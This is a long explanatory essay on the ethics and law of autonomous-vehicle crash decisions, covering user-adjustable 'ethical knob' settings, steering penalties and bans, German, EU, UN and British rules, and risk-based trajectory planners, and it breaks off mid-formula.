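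In *Recognize Everyone's Interests*, Scharding objects that the trolley problem assumes without proof that killing one person to spare a larger number is ethical, and defends a "proportional risk" solution instead. Someone who shares this doubt might prefer to leave the choice to chance, but Kirchmair points out that random choices would kill more people over time than always saving the larger group. If the choice is between five people and one, a coin toss kills three on average, while always saving the five kills one.

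### More people in the car than outside it

The bottom row of the table changes only the numbers of people in the first worked example of the ethical knob, where a car set to 0.6 steered. There are now four passengers and two third parties. Contissa and colleagues multiply the weighted risk of steering by four, to get 1.2, and that of holding course by two, to get 0.72. Steering now has the higher weighted risk, so the car holds its course.

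An impartial car also holds course here, since steering means 2.0 expected deaths and holding course 1.8. To find the switching point, we put the number of people into the earlier formula, with n_third for the third parties and n_pass for the passengers:

x < (n_third · p_hold) / (n_third · p_hold + n_pass · p_steer) = 1.8 / (1.8 + 2.0) ≈ 0.47

The car steers at settings below about 0.47, even though steering is expected to cause more deaths. At x = 0.4, for example, the weighted risk is 0.8 for steering and 1.08 for holding course. A user who chose that setting out of concern for other people would raise the expected death toll by 0.2. Altruistic settings save lives only as long as the people in the car do not outnumber those outside by too much.

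The same setting can also lead to different choices depending on how many people are in the car. With two third parties ahead and the same risks, the switching point is 0.78 for a user travelling alone, 0.64 with two people in the car, 0.55 with three and 0.47 with four. A car set to 0.6 would steer with two people on board and hold its course with three. An altruist who gives three colleagues a lift risks their safety as well as his own, and Millar's argument that a passenger may decide about his own life does not extend to their lives.

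A maximin setting steers the car in this case too, because the highest individual risk is 0.9 if the car holds course and 0.5 if it steers. Neither rule takes into account the chance that everyone survives, which also favours steering. If the people in each group live or die together, as they might in a single violent impact, steering has a 50 per cent chance of killing nobody and holding course has a 10 per cent chance. If each person's fate is independent, the chances are about 6 per cent and 1 per cent. Somebody who cared most about everyone surviving would steer and accept the slightly higher average number of deaths. A rule based on expected harm leaves out that preference, because it treats a 50 per cent chance of four deaths as equal to two certain deaths.

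### Putting a price on steering

With a steering penalty, the car steers only if doing so saves more than the penalty:

H_hold − H_steer > k

When steering would harm fewer people on average, the penalty k can decide whether the car steers. In the case with one pedestrian ahead (0.9) and one passer-by (0.6), steering prevents 0.3 deaths on average, so a penalty of 0.3 or more keeps the car on its course. With five pedestrians ahead and one passer-by, steering saves four lives, so the penalty would have to be at least 4. When steering would harm more people, as in the case of the three passers-by, the left-hand side is negative and the car holds its course even if k is zero.

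A penalty on steering can still matter in the case of the four passengers if the user is an altruist, because the car then compares weighted harms. At x = 0.4, steering has the lower weighted harm by 0.28, so a penalty above 0.28 keeps the car on its course and reduces the expected death toll from 2.0 to 1.8. Here the bias towards holding course corrects the bias towards strangers only by chance.

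The moral reason for penalizing a swerve is the belief that it is worse to kill someone by turning towards him than by failing to turn away from somebody else. A swerve can also make a car skid or surprise the drivers around it, but if the planner estimates H_steer properly, it already includes those dangers, and a penalty would count them twice. A car may also acquire a penalty that nobody wrote down, if it learns from human raters who reward inaction.

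If the moral reason is the one that counts, a fixed penalty is a poor way to express it. Suppose a pedestrian ahead has a 0.4 risk of dying if the car holds its course, and there is an empty grass verge beside the road. Steering onto the grass would harm nobody and prevent 0.4 expected deaths. With k at 0.5, the car would still hold its course, because the penalty for steering is larger than the expected deaths it would prevent.

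Multiplying works better than adding. Let m be the number of deaths ahead that it takes to justify one death caused by steering into a third party. In cases where only third parties are at risk, the car steers when

m · H_steer < H_hold

With m = 3, the car swerves onto an empty verge, because 3 × 0 = 0. It also swerves into one passer-by to save five pedestrians, since 3 is less than 5. With one pedestrian at 0.9 and one passer-by at 0.6, it stays on course, since 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, which is more than 0.9. A higher m requires more lives at risk ahead to justify swerving into someone. As m grows without limit, the rule approaches a ban on steering into people, however many lives are at risk ahead.

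Pickering and Burnham simulate one algorithm that steers towards the least severe injuries and a "deontological" one, which they base on Kant. The deontological car never changes its intended course, whether or not a collision is unavoidable. Taken literally, this rule would forbid even the harmless swerve onto the grass, which the narrower ban in the table allows. Few followers of Kant would accept a ban that strict.

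Even the narrower ban needs a threshold, because a car in a busy street can rarely rule out hitting someone after a swerve. Suppose the pedestrian ahead has a 90 per cent risk of dying, and swerving would give a passer-by a 2 per cent risk. If the ban covers every risk above zero, the car will stay on course and probably kill the pedestrian to spare the passer-by that small risk. *Automated Driving Without Ethics* suggests that engineers could define the threshold as a given probability of serious injury. The ban would then apply only above that level, which someone would have to choose.

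### Is holding course an omission?

Both the penalty and the ban are based on the assumption that a car merely lets people die if it drives on, but kills someone if it turns. Kirchmair describes two German cases, much older than driverless cars, that are relevant to whether this difference should matter.

In 1915 the jurist Josef Kohler imagined a driver who can no longer stop in time but can still steer. There are people straight ahead, to the left and to the right, and none of them can get away. The driver turns and kills one person, but if he had kept straight, another would have died. Kohler asked whether the law could punish him and answered "certainly not". In 1951 Hans Welzel, a criminal lawyer, described a runaway freight wagon heading down a mountain towards a passenger train standing in a station. At the last moment a railway official switches the points and sends the wagon onto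 a siding, where it kills three workers, as he had foreseen. Welzel did not consider him culpable.

Both men intervened and killed people who would otherwise have lived, and neither deserved punishment, but Kirchmair warns against concluding that cars should therefore steer. Kohler and Welzel were asking whether to punish one person after an emergency, whereas a rule for cars settles in advance what thousands of vehicles will do. We can excuse the official without wanting a regulation that requires every official to do the same. Similarly, a court might excuse a frightened driver who stayed in his lane and hit five people, but that would not entitle a manufacturer to program its cars to do so.

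Contissa and colleagues go further and argue that choosing in advance removes the distinction. In case (a), a human driver who holds his course and kills several pedestrians can appeal to the principle that causing a death deliberately is worse than failing to prevent one. They argue that a programmer cannot, because he has decided beforehand that the car will kill the larger group, and writing "hold course" into the software is as much an action as writing "steer". The same applies to a user who selects a setting, so Contissa and colleagues apply harm minimisation to case (a).

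They are right that the programmer is responsible for either rule. Kirchmair similarly argues that the state would need to justify forbidding cars to save the larger group just as much as requiring them to. But that does not make the two rules morally equivalent. Hospitals also decide in advance that surgeons may not kill a healthy patient to save five others with his organs. Adopting that policy is an action, and people may die because of it, but the policy still distinguishes between killing and letting die, and most of us think it should. If choosing in advance removed that distinction for cars, it would also remove it for surgeons.

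The car is what hits the pedestrians, which is a stronger reason to doubt that it merely "lets" them die. In Foot's original trolley case, the tram's driver makes the decision. She argued that he would kill someone on either track, so he faced two duties not to kill and could choose the track with fewer people. Thomson replaced the driver with a bystander at the switch, who would only let five people die if he did nothing. She supposed that most people would allow the bystander to divert the tram too, which made it hard to explain both judgments by the difference between killing and letting die. If a driverless car resembles Foot's driver, holding course is not an omission.

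In *The New Trolley Problem*, Woollard says that an agent does harm when an unbroken chain of what she calls substantial facts leads from his behaviour to the harm. Suppose Bob pushes a boulder down a slope and it crushes Victor. Bob does harm, because every link is something that happens: he pushes, the boulder rolls, and it hits Victor. If the boulder is already rolling towards Victor and Bob does not drive his car into its path, he merely allows the harm, because his only connection with the death is that his car was not there. By this test, a car that drives on into a pedestrian appears to do harm, because it moves forward, reaches him and hits him, and no link is a mere absence.

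Woollard is more cautious, because the immediate agent is a machine and the people responsible made their decisions long before. She says the answer depends on how we understand a driverless car's behaviour, what kinds of cars companies build, and what people expect of those who put them on the road. She thinks we may have to negotiate a new distinction for cars rather than discover how the old one applies. On the other side, she cites Hübner and White, who argued in 2018 that a rule that ignores the difference between doing and allowing harm would probably contradict basic legal standards.

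A steering penalty is also hard to define in practice. On a bend, a car has to turn its wheels to stay in its lane, and because the planner keeps choosing new trajectories, nothing in the software corresponds to leaving things as they are. Engineers would have to define a default path, such as the middle of the current lane, and their choice would determine whom the penalty protects. That default would put a pedestrian in the lane at greater risk and one on the pavement at less, even on a bend where the car would have to steer to hit the pedestrian in the lane and could hit the one on the pavement by going straight.

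### Using people and targeting them

Some deontologists can accept all of this, including that the programmer of a car that holds its course has done something, and still object to a car that steers into someone. They object to the instruction to turn towards a person who was in no danger, because it treats that person as a tool for saving others. Kirchmair quotes a government-appointed ethics commission that drew on a German court ruling about hijacked aircraft, which held that sacrificing innocent people degrades them to "mere instruments". This is part of the basis for the commission's rule against sacrificing people who had no part in creating the risk.

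The word "instrument" fits some crashes better than others. A discussion of driverless trains from Stanford CIS, a centre for law and technology, compares diverting a train with stopping it by pushing a large man in front of it. Pushing the man works only if the train hits him, so whoever pushes him intends his death. Someone who diverts the train foresees a death, but the plan doesn't depend on it. A car that swerves around five pedestrians and hits a passer-by is like the diverted train, because there would have been even more reason to swerve if the pavement had been empty.

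A car could still use someone in the stricter sense. Suppose its brakes have failed on a hill and the planner steers into a group of cyclists because the impact will slow the car before it reaches a crowded square. The cost function adds up deaths in the same way as before, so it does not distinguish between the two situations. A planner could check for the difference by leaving out the people at the side and scoring the options again. Swerving scores even better without the passer-by, whereas removing the cyclists removes the reason for steering, since nothing would slow the car. A constraint based on this check would forbid the car to use the cyclists but still allow the swerve towards the passer-by.

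Leben takes up the separate charge of targeting by discussing an article by Jesse Kirkpatrick, who complained that a car choosing between two motorcyclists would hit the one with a helmet because he is more likely to survive. Suppose the rider straight ahead has no helmet and a 0.5 risk of dying, and the rider at the side has a helmet and a 0.3 risk. Harm minimisation and maximin would both steer the car into the rider with the helmet. Kirkpatrick worried that this would discourage people from wearing helmets. Leben dismisses this because a rider is far more likely to have an ordinary crash, where a helmet protects him, than to be one of two possible victims of a driverless car. On fairness, he replies that the algorithm has no goal of hitting or punishing anyone and only selects the best outcome for the worst-off person.

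That answers the charge of malice, but the careful rider still goes from no risk to a 30 per cent risk of death because he bought a helmet. A steering penalty above 0.2 would spare him by keeping the car on its course. Perhaps the best argument for a bias towards holding course is that the car then hits whoever happened to be ahead, without comparing people to find the one most likely to survive. However, holding course raises the average risk of death, by 0.2 in this case.

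Kirchmair's main reply to the objection about instruments is that car crashes are seldom targeted killings. Shooting down a hijacked plane is certain to kill its passengers, whereas a car usually compares chances of harm, and nobody writing the software knows who the victims will be. The German commission considered a similar argument, that if a program reduces the risk to every road user equally, then before anyone can identify the victims, it is in the interest of everyone, including the people it later sacrifices.

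The condition of equal benefit is hard to meet. In a thousand crashes like the one in the first row of the table, with five people in the road and one on the pavement, harm minimisation reduces the deaths from 5,000 to 1,000, but all 1,000 are people on the pavement who would have lived if the cars had held their course. Most of them presumably cross roads and ride in cars too, and so benefit from the rule at other times. Someone who rarely does either, such as a small child who plays outside her house, bears the extra risk and gets little in return.

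## Legal rules as limits on the setting

Germany and the European Union now have legal rules about whom a car may endanger in a crash, and a car must follow these as well as its user's setting. How far such a rule limits the setting depends on its wording and on how engineers build it into the planner.

### Three ways to encode a rule

The ban on crossing a solid line in the middle of the road is a simple example. Engineers can encode it in three ways.

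1. As a hard constraint. The planner deletes every trajectory that crosses the line and scores only the rest.
2. In a strict order of priority. The planner compares trajectories by the danger to people, and uses first the line and then travel time to break ties.
3. As a penalty. Crossing the line adds a fixed amount to the cost function, alongside the costs of harm and delay.

The table compares them using invented penalties of 1,000 points for a death, 50 for crossing the line and 10 for each minute of delay. The opposite lane is empty in every case, so crossing endangers nobody.

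| Situation | Hard constraint | Strict order | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cyclist swerves into the lane; braking leaves a 40% risk of killing him | Brakes | Crosses | Crosses (50 points against 400) |
| The same, but braking leaves a 2% risk | Brakes | Crosses | Brakes (20 against 50) |
| A broken-down van blocks the lane for six minutes | Waits | Waits | Crosses (50 against 60) |

The hard constraint keeps the car behind the line even at a 40 per cent risk to the cyclist's life. With the penalty, the car accepts a 2 per cent risk to a cyclist rather than enter an empty lane, yet crosses the same line to save six minutes. No single penalty fixes both problems, because it would have to be below 20 points for the car to cross in the cyclist case and above 60 to keep it from crossing in the van case. The engineer would also have to reduce the points assigned to delay.

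In *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, Gerdes and Thornton (2016) suggested treating collision avoidance as a constraint and traffic laws as costs. They argued that human drivers already treat traffic laws this way, for instance when they cross a double yellow line to pass a double-parked vehicle. In their simulation of a blocked lane, a car with hard constraints on the lane boundaries stops and stays there, blocking the traffic behind it. With softer boundaries, it passes on the left in a passing zone or uses the shoulder. Thornton, Pan and colleagues (2017) developed the approach further in *Incorporating Ethical Considerations Into Automated Vehicle Control*. In *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations*, Thornton (2018) reports tests with a real vehicle on an obstructed road with a double yellow line.

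Gerdes has since taken a stricter view of traffic law. In an interview for Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), about work with Ford, he says a car should break the traffic code only when it must to avoid a collision, which matches the strict order in the table. For example, if a bicycle enters the car's lane and nothing is coming the other way, the car may cross the double yellow line. He thinks this would not break the law, because court decisions and jury instructions allow for such cases.

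### When every option breaks a rule

Suppose a car is now coming the other way, and hard constraints forbid hitting either it or the cyclist. If the autonomous vehicle cannot brake in time to avoid the cyclist, no trajectory satisfies both constraints. Mathematicians call such a problem infeasible. A planner that only reports infeasibility is useless, because the vehicle is still moving and needs a trajectory to follow.

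Gerdes and Thornton's remedy is a slack variable, which lets the planner break a constraint, at a very high penalty, only when no option satisfies every constraint. The penalties then determine which constraint it breaks. They are highest for hitting pedestrians and cyclists, followed by hitting vehicles, then other objects, and lowest for breaking traffic law. The car only has to recognise what kind of thing is in front of it, without predicting anyone's injuries.

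Under that ranking, the car would swerve into the oncoming car to spare the cyclist. Gerdes rejects this manoeuvre in the later interview because the other driver was obeying the law and had no part in the conflict. Slack variables guarantee that the planner finds an answer, but the answer depends entirely on the ranking someone gave it.

Another remedy is to relax the rules and search again. In a scenario from *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021), a car approaches a parked vehicle with pedestrians nearby and cannot satisfy every rule. It stops behind the parked vehicle, which breaks one rule and satisfies the others.

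Hong Wang and colleagues used a strict order in a 2020 controller based on lexicographic optimisation. *Learning to Drive Ethically* (2025) describes a framework of this type, which ranks road users by priority and reduces the collision risk for each in turn. A strict order always produces an answer, but finding that answer is slow because the usual method solves a separate optimisation problem for each rule, starting with the top one, and fixes each result before moving to the next.

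In *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) avoid the repetition by rounding each violation to a step and combining the steps into a single number. In decimal form, a path with no collision, a lane violation of 3 and a delay of 7 scores 037. A path that breaks only the collision rule, by one step, scores 100. The planner chooses the path with the lower score. Since the last two digits never exceed 99, no saving on lanes or time can outweigh a step towards a collision. A small weight can imitate a strict priority for the same reason when risks come in steps.

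Other engineers still prefer penalties. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) sorts nine families of rules into four tiers: safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency. The penalties differ between tiers by orders of magnitude, and the planner recalculates ten times a second. Only the physical limits on acceleration, steering and speed are hard constraints. The penalties favour the higher tiers but don't guarantee them priority, partly because the planner squares each violation, which makes the penalty for small violations very low. With invented weights of 1,000 for safety and 1 for comfort, a safety violation of 0.1 has a penalty of 1,000 × 0.1² = 10, while a comfort violation of 4 has a penalty of 1 × 4² = 16. The planner would therefore cut slightly into a safety margin to avoid braking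 harshly.

In 150 recorded traffic scenarios, their controller followed the safety and regulatory rules about as well on average as a replay of the recorded driving, although its compliance with speed limits was 2.3 percentage points lower. It also logs how far it broke each rule in every cycle, so an investigator can check this afterwards.

None of these methods helps if the planner detects the conflict too late. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of a car overtaking a long truck as it approaches a no-overtaking sign. Every step is legal until the sign is close, and by then the car may not have time to finish overtaking or drop back safely.

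### Keeping the law above the setting

A traffic rule such as the ban on crossing a solid line should rank below safety, as the cyclist example shows. But a rule about whom the car may sacrifice must rank above the user's setting, because otherwise the user could override it.

A penalty does not ensure this. Suppose a truck drifts towards the car, and staying in the lane gives the passenger a 50 per cent risk of dying. The car could escape onto the pavement, which gives a pedestrian a 10 per cent risk and carries a legal penalty of 0.3. The two costs are

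cost of staying = 0.5x

cost of using the pavement = 0.1(1 − x) + 0.3

At x = 0.6, the totals are 0.30 for staying on the road and 0.34 for driving onto the pavement, so the car stays on the road. At x = 0.7, they are 0.35 and 0.33, so it drives onto the pavement. Setting x above about 0.67 in effect switches the rule off for this crash. If the rule were a hard constraint, the planner would remove the pavement option before applying x.

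The law sometimes deliberately leaves two considerations unranked. The rulebooks that Wongpiromsarn uses can represent this because they allow some pairs of rules to have no order. A weighted sum treats all rules as equally important, and a strict order ranks every one. But Halder and colleagues point out that with unranked rules, the planner may have several trajectories and no way to choose between them. A user's setting could make that choice without overriding any legal rule.

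### A cap on selfishness

A legislature could also limit the dial itself. Suppose the law forbids a car to protect its passenger whenever the third party's risk of dying is at least k times the passenger's. In the basic formula for the ethical knob, the car holds its course and protects the passenger when

x > p_hold / (p_hold + p_steer)

Let r be the third party's risk divided by the passenger's, so that r = p_hold / p_steer. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by p_steer turns the switching point into r / (r + 1). This rises with r, so among the cases the law covers, the switching point is lowest where r = k. A setting that obeys the law there obeys it in all of them, which gives the cap

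x ≤ k / (k + 1)

provided that ties go to the third party. For k = 10 the cap is 10/11, or about 0.91, which rules out a setting of 0.95. In the earlier example, a car at 0.95 killed a pedestrian to spare its passenger a 10 per cent risk. The ratio there was exactly 10, so the cap would have prevented it. With k = 2 the cap falls to 0.67, and with k = 1 it is 0.5, the impartial setting.

The derivation assumes one passenger, one third party and accurate risk estimates. With n passengers and one third party, the planner multiplies the passengers' side by n, and the cap becomes k / (k + n). For k = 10 and four passengers, the cap is 0.71. If the car may underestimate the third party's relative risk by a factor of e, the cap must fall to k / (k + e), which is 0.83 for k = 10 and e = 2. A fixed cap of 0.91 would be too high in both cases.

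The planner could instead apply the rule directly, removing the option that protects the passenger whenever the ratio of the risks reaches k. This works for any number of passengers, but it doesn't correct errors in the estimates. In the one-against-one case, a setting of 0.95 would then give the same result as 0.91, and the car should tell the user this. The cap also limits only the ratio, so it applies even when the risks are tiny. Some planners also limit the absolute risk they may impose on anyone.

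### What the German rules require

Germany's transport ministry set up a commission in 2016 under Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge, with members from law, philosophy, the churches and the car industry. Rule 8 of the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) concerns decisions between one human life and another. It states that such decisions depend on the actual situation, and that nobody can standardise them or program them in a way that is "ethically unquestionable". Rule 9 has four parts:

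- It forbids any distinction by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution.
- It forbids offsetting victims against one another.
- It accepts that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".
- It forbids those who help create the risks of traffic to sacrifice people who are not involved.

The commission's explanation gives some support to personal settings. It describes a car on a hillside road with children playing ahead. A human driver could choose to go over the cliff, but in an automated car a programmer makes that choice for him, and the commission worried about the state prescribing a correct answer. It also held that nobody has a duty to sacrifice his own life for others. A setting that lets a user volunteer to sacrifice himself seems consistent with this reasoning, but one that makes the car swerve into someone on the pavement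 to save the user is not, since that person has no part in the risk.

An oncoming driver takes part in the risks of traffic, so rule 9 leaves more room for self-protection at the driver's expense than at the expense of a pedestrian on the pavement. A setting that gives all third parties the same weight cannot express this difference.

The Autonomous Driving Act of 2021 turned part of this into law. Under section 1e(2) of the Road Traffic Act, in the translation that Kirchmair uses, a car with an autonomous driving function needs an accident-avoidance system that

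- is designed to avoid and reduce harm;
- gives human life the highest priority when harm to one legal interest or another is unavoidable;
- does not weight lives by personal characteristics when harm to human life is unavoidable.

Being a passenger is hardly a personal characteristic like age or gender, so the section by itself might have allowed extra weight for passengers. A 2022 decree largely ruled this out. When a car can save its occupants only by endangering other people, the protection of those people "must not be subordinated to" that of the occupants. Kirchmair calls this the "Mercedes rule" because it responded to a Mercedes representative's statement that the company's self-driving cars would put their occupants first.

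The decree is most naturally read as a cap with k = 1. At equal risks, any setting above 0.5 favors the passenger and so subordinates the other person. A manufacturer might argue that the decree forbids only a strict priority for passengers and allows a mild preference. Settings below 0.5 are allowed on either reading, since the decree does not forbid subordinating the passenger.

### European, United Nations and British rules

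According to Kirchmair, an expert group appointed by the European Commission declined in its 2020 report to give a concrete solution for every dilemma, partly because switching a car from ordinary risk reduction to a special dilemma mode may be difficult. The group also called for the public to take part in the decision. That position does not endorse or rule out user settings.

The type-approval rules that followed are more definite. A manufacturer needs type approval to sell a model in the EU, and Commission Regulation 2022/1426, adopted in August 2022, sets the conditions for fully automated vehicles. The system must brake or swerve to avoid reasonably foreseeable collisions and minimise risks to occupants and other road users. It may not weight people by personal characteristics or prioritise the lives of occupants over those of people outside the vehicle. This again suggests a ceiling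 of 0.5, though an altruistic range below it appears possible. Every position on a dial would presumably have to comply, because the approval covers the system as sold.

UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, leaves the least room. It applies to cars whose driver must be ready to take over, and it is binding in the EU. As Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, summarises it, the car may swerve to avoid an imminent collision only under three conditions:

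- Swerving is at least as safe for the occupants and other road users as braking.
- It does not cause a collision with another vehicle or road user in the car's predicted path.
- It does not force a vehicle in the target lane to brake unmanageably.

In case (a), with several pedestrians ahead and one passer-by at the side, the second condition keeps the car in its lane. In cases (b) and (c), the car could spare the pedestrians only by swerving and killing its passenger. If the first condition protects each group separately, it forbids that swerve too, however many pedestrians are ahead. The ethical knob then has no effect in any of the three cases, and even an altruistic passenger cannot choose to sacrifice himself. If the first condition instead refers to everyone's combined safety, the car might still swerve in case (c).

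Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to issue safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A car could meet that standard on average while shifting some danger from passengers to pedestrians, so the standard alone does not rule out a personal setting, though more detailed principles could. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) examines the Act alongside the German and EU rules and notes that "safety" and "risk" have no fixed meaning in everyday language.

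In 2023, Kirchmair found no federal or state rule on crash dilemmas in the United States. Arizona, for example, requires a failing car to reach a "minimal risk condition", but the definition covers the risk of a crash, not who bears that risk.

### Personal characteristics as forbidden inputs

Under the ban on weighing personal characteristics, the weight the planner gives to a person's harm may not depend on age, gender or health, whatever the user prefers. A user could not tell the car to favour children. A mother probably could not give her daughter in the back seat a higher weight for being a child either, since both the German section and the EU regulation cover human life in general.

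Personal characteristics can still affect the result through the injury probabilities. An elderly pedestrian is more likely than a young adult to die in the same impact, so an accurate injury model would give him a higher risk, and harm minimisation would tend to protect him. It is unclear whether this counts as weighting by age, and the EU regulation makes the question harder because it also requires manufacturers to take the vulnerability of road users into account. Manufacturers could satisfy both provisions by estimating vulnerability by type of road user, such as pedestrian, cyclist or car occupant, and ignoring differences within each type. The car would then treat frail and strong pedestrians alike, which would make its injury estimates less accurate.

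Removing an input does not ensure equal treatment either. Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, points out that sensors have more trouble detecting small objects, which puts children at a disadvantage, and that training data may include too few people from some groups. To find and correct such errors, engineers have to label the data by the characteristics the planner must ignore. The ban therefore makes sense for decisions in a crash, but applying it to testing would keep engineers from finding the unequal treatment it is meant to prevent.

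### May a car count people?

The German commission recorded that it had reached no consensus on whether the number of people saved should decide a crash choice. It likened software that lowers everyone's risk by the same amount to compulsory vaccination, which also harms a few people nobody can identify in advance, but it refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It suggested that saving as many people as possible might be right when several lives are already in immediate danger. The 2021 Act neither repeats the ban on offsetting victims nor requires cars to save the larger group.

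Whether the law lets a planner count people affects how a user's setting works. In the earlier example with four passengers and two third parties, a car set to 0.6 held its course because the planner multiplied each risk by the number of people. If the law forbade this, the planner would compare 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for the passengers with 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for the third parties, and the same car would steer.

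Most German legal scholars think the constitution's guarantee of human dignity forbids offsetting lives. Kirchmair doubts that this holds elsewhere in Europe. The European Convention on Human Rights protects life in Article 2 but has no explicit dignity clause. He also cites the Moscow theatre siege, where rescuers used a gas that endangered both the hostages and their captors. The European Court of Human Rights accepted the use of gas because the hostages had a real chance of surviving. A swerve that puts a smaller group at risk, without certain death, might be similarly defensible. He admits the comparison is imperfect, because the gas was also meant to save the people it endangered, while a swerve does not benefit the passer-by it hits.

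Gerdes wants to avoid counting casualties. He argues that a driver owes a duty of care to every other road user. If someone breaches that duty and causes a conflict, the car should do all it physically can to avoid hitting them, but it may not involve anyone else in the collision. So if a cyclist swerves in front of the car, the car may hit the cyclist rather than swerve into a law-abiding driver, even if hitting the driver would do less harm. This rule gives a clear answer when one person is at fault, but it helps much less when the car's brakes fail in front of five pedestrians on a crossing, since none of them has breached any duty.

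Public opinion gives Kirchmair some support. *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers* (Kallioinen, Pershina and colleagues, 2019) found that people largely judged human drivers and self-driving cars alike, but were more inclined to want the cars to minimise harm. In a 2025 book, Kirchmair and Norbert Paulo report that 81.6 per cent of participants in one study preferred to save more lives even when they could choose equal treatment. But Hölzer checked the study's supplement and found the figures apparently reversed, with 81.6 per cent for equal treatment and 17.9 per cent for saving more lives.

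### Should legislatures settle these cases?

Kirchmair argues that states must legislate on how autonomous vehicles make life-and-death decisions. Article 2 obliges states to take reasonable measures against known dangers to life, which includes regulating traffic. In his view, private companies and individuals have no right to make such decisions about others, except in emergencies such as when their own lives are at stake, and if parliament doesn't decide, the manufacturer will. He therefore considers the German Act a useful start but a poor model for other countries, since it doesn't settle whether a car may consider the number of people at risk. He would also like more precise law, because software needs numerical values where a human driver can follow a general principle.

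Rule 8 of the German commission weighs against a statutory rule. If the right decision depends on details that nobody can foresee, a statute will get some cases wrong, and in every car at once. But the software still has to do something in those cases, so this argument supports a modest rule better than it supports having none.

Hölzer's objection is more practical. Cars cannot always tell how many people are in front of them, and swerving adds hard-to-predict dangers, such as a rollover or a second collision. A law that required cars to steer towards the smaller group would therefore rely on information they often lack. He wants braking in the lane to be the default until cars can estimate these risks reliably. That default would still be a legal rule, and it would favour people outside the lane, so he disagrees with Kirchmair more about what the law should require than about whether to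 legislate.

Kirchmair's argument also does not require one fixed setting for everyone. A parliament could meet its duty to protect third parties by setting a cap and letting users choose any setting up to it. He thinks Article 2 neither requires nor forbids saving the larger group, and that the Court might leave states some discretion. Neighbouring countries could then choose different values of k. A car set to 0.8 would be legal where k is 10, but its setting would have to drop to 0.5 when it entered a country where k is 1.

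## Trajectory planners with adjustable ethical weights

The crash cases so far give the car two options, as simulations often do. In one simulation by Pickering and Burnham, a car travelling at 72 km/h is 10 metres from a barrier and a group of pedestrians. Emergency braking slows it to 62 km/h by impact, and the software chooses a steering angle of either zero or about 9 degrees. A planner in traffic may compare a hundred trajectories several times a second, and most of the risks it compares are small. An ethical weight then affects how closely the car passes a cyclist as well as whom it hits in a crash.

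### How the Munich planner estimates risk

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a much-discussed planner of this kind from a group at the Technical University of Munich. It is designed to spread risk fairly among road users instead of protecting the passenger first, and the group released the code. Geisslinger's doctoral thesis, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), adds many details.

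Every tenth of a second, the software generates candidate trajectories for the next two seconds. It combines different sideways movements with different speeds along the road, using smooth curves that a car can follow. For each candidate, it estimates the risk to every road user, defined as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would cause.

The collision probability comes from a neural network that takes in a map and up to two seconds of each road user's past movement. For each future moment, the network predicts a bell-shaped spread of each road user's likely positions. The collision probability is roughly the share of that spread that the car's outline would cover.

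The harm model has two steps. The first works out how abruptly the crash would change a person's speed:

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) · √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 · v_A · v_B · cos α)

A is the road user whose harm we want to know, B is the other party, m is mass, v is speed, and α is the angle between their directions of travel. The square root is their relative speed, and the fraction in front gives the lighter party the larger share of it. Suppose a 1,400 kg car travelling at 50 km/h runs into the back of a cyclist who is riding at 20 km/h and weighs 100 kg with his bicycle. Their relative speed is 30 km/h, so the cyclist's speed changes by 28 km/h and the car's by 2 km/h.

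The second step turns this change into a harm between 0 and 1:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁ · Δv − c_area))

This is an S-shaped curve that rises with Δv. The researchers fitted the coefficients to American crash records, so H is the probability of an injury graded serious or worse. The curve is steeper for pedestrians and cyclists than for people inside a vehicle. The term c_area adjusts for the part of the vehicle that takes the impact. In the raw data, impacts on the driver's side appeared more harmful than those on the other side because the driver's seat is occupied more often, so the researchers made the two sides symmetrical. The model does not include age or gender.

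Geisslinger and colleagues choose not to judge whether death is worse than a lifelong disability. This avoids the dispute over how many injuries equal a death, but it also hides large differences between crashes. In Monfort and Mueller's data, braking from 77 to 49 km/h cuts a struck pedestrian's risk of death by more than 65 percentage points, but it can at most halve the risk of serious or fatal injury. A planner using Geisslinger's harm model would assign much less benefit to braking than one that counted deaths.

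The risk changes from moment to moment along a trajectory, and the planner keeps only the highest value. Adding the values would count the same possible collision repeatedly, for example as a risk of hitting a cyclist after 1.3 seconds and again after 1.4 seconds.

### A limit on acceptable risk

Before scoring the candidate paths, the planner sorts them into four levels of validity and considers only those in the highest non-empty level. One of the sorting tests is a hard constraint, the maximum acceptable risk R_max. If overtaking a group of cyclists exceeds R_max and staying behind them does not, the planner discards the overtaking path, however much time it would save. If every path exceeds R_max, the planner compares them all by risk alone, ignoring comfort and travel time.

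For the car itself, the planner combines the risks of colliding with different road users. If overtaking involves two separate risks of 0.03, the combined risk is 1 − 0.97 × 0.97, or about 0.059. With a limit of 0.05, the car would have to stay behind, although either risk alone would be acceptable. The planner doesn't combine risks for other people, because the car cannot detect all the dangers they face.

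Geisslinger and colleagues do not propose a value for the risk limit R_max. They point out that speed limits already implicitly set how much risk a society accepts in exchange for mobility, and they suggest the current safety of human drivers as a first indication of what the value should be. They also think the value concerns everyone on the road. That is a reason not to leave it to the passenger, because an impatient user who raised the limit would also be accepting risk on behalf of cyclists. The limit applies to one two-second plan at a time, so a car could stay within it all day and still accumulate considerable risk.

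### Four principles in one cost

The planner scores the remaining trajectories by adding costs for risk, comfort and travel time. The risk cost for n road users is itself a weighted sum:

J_risk = w_B · J_B + w_E · J_E + w_M · J_M − (w_B / n) · J_R

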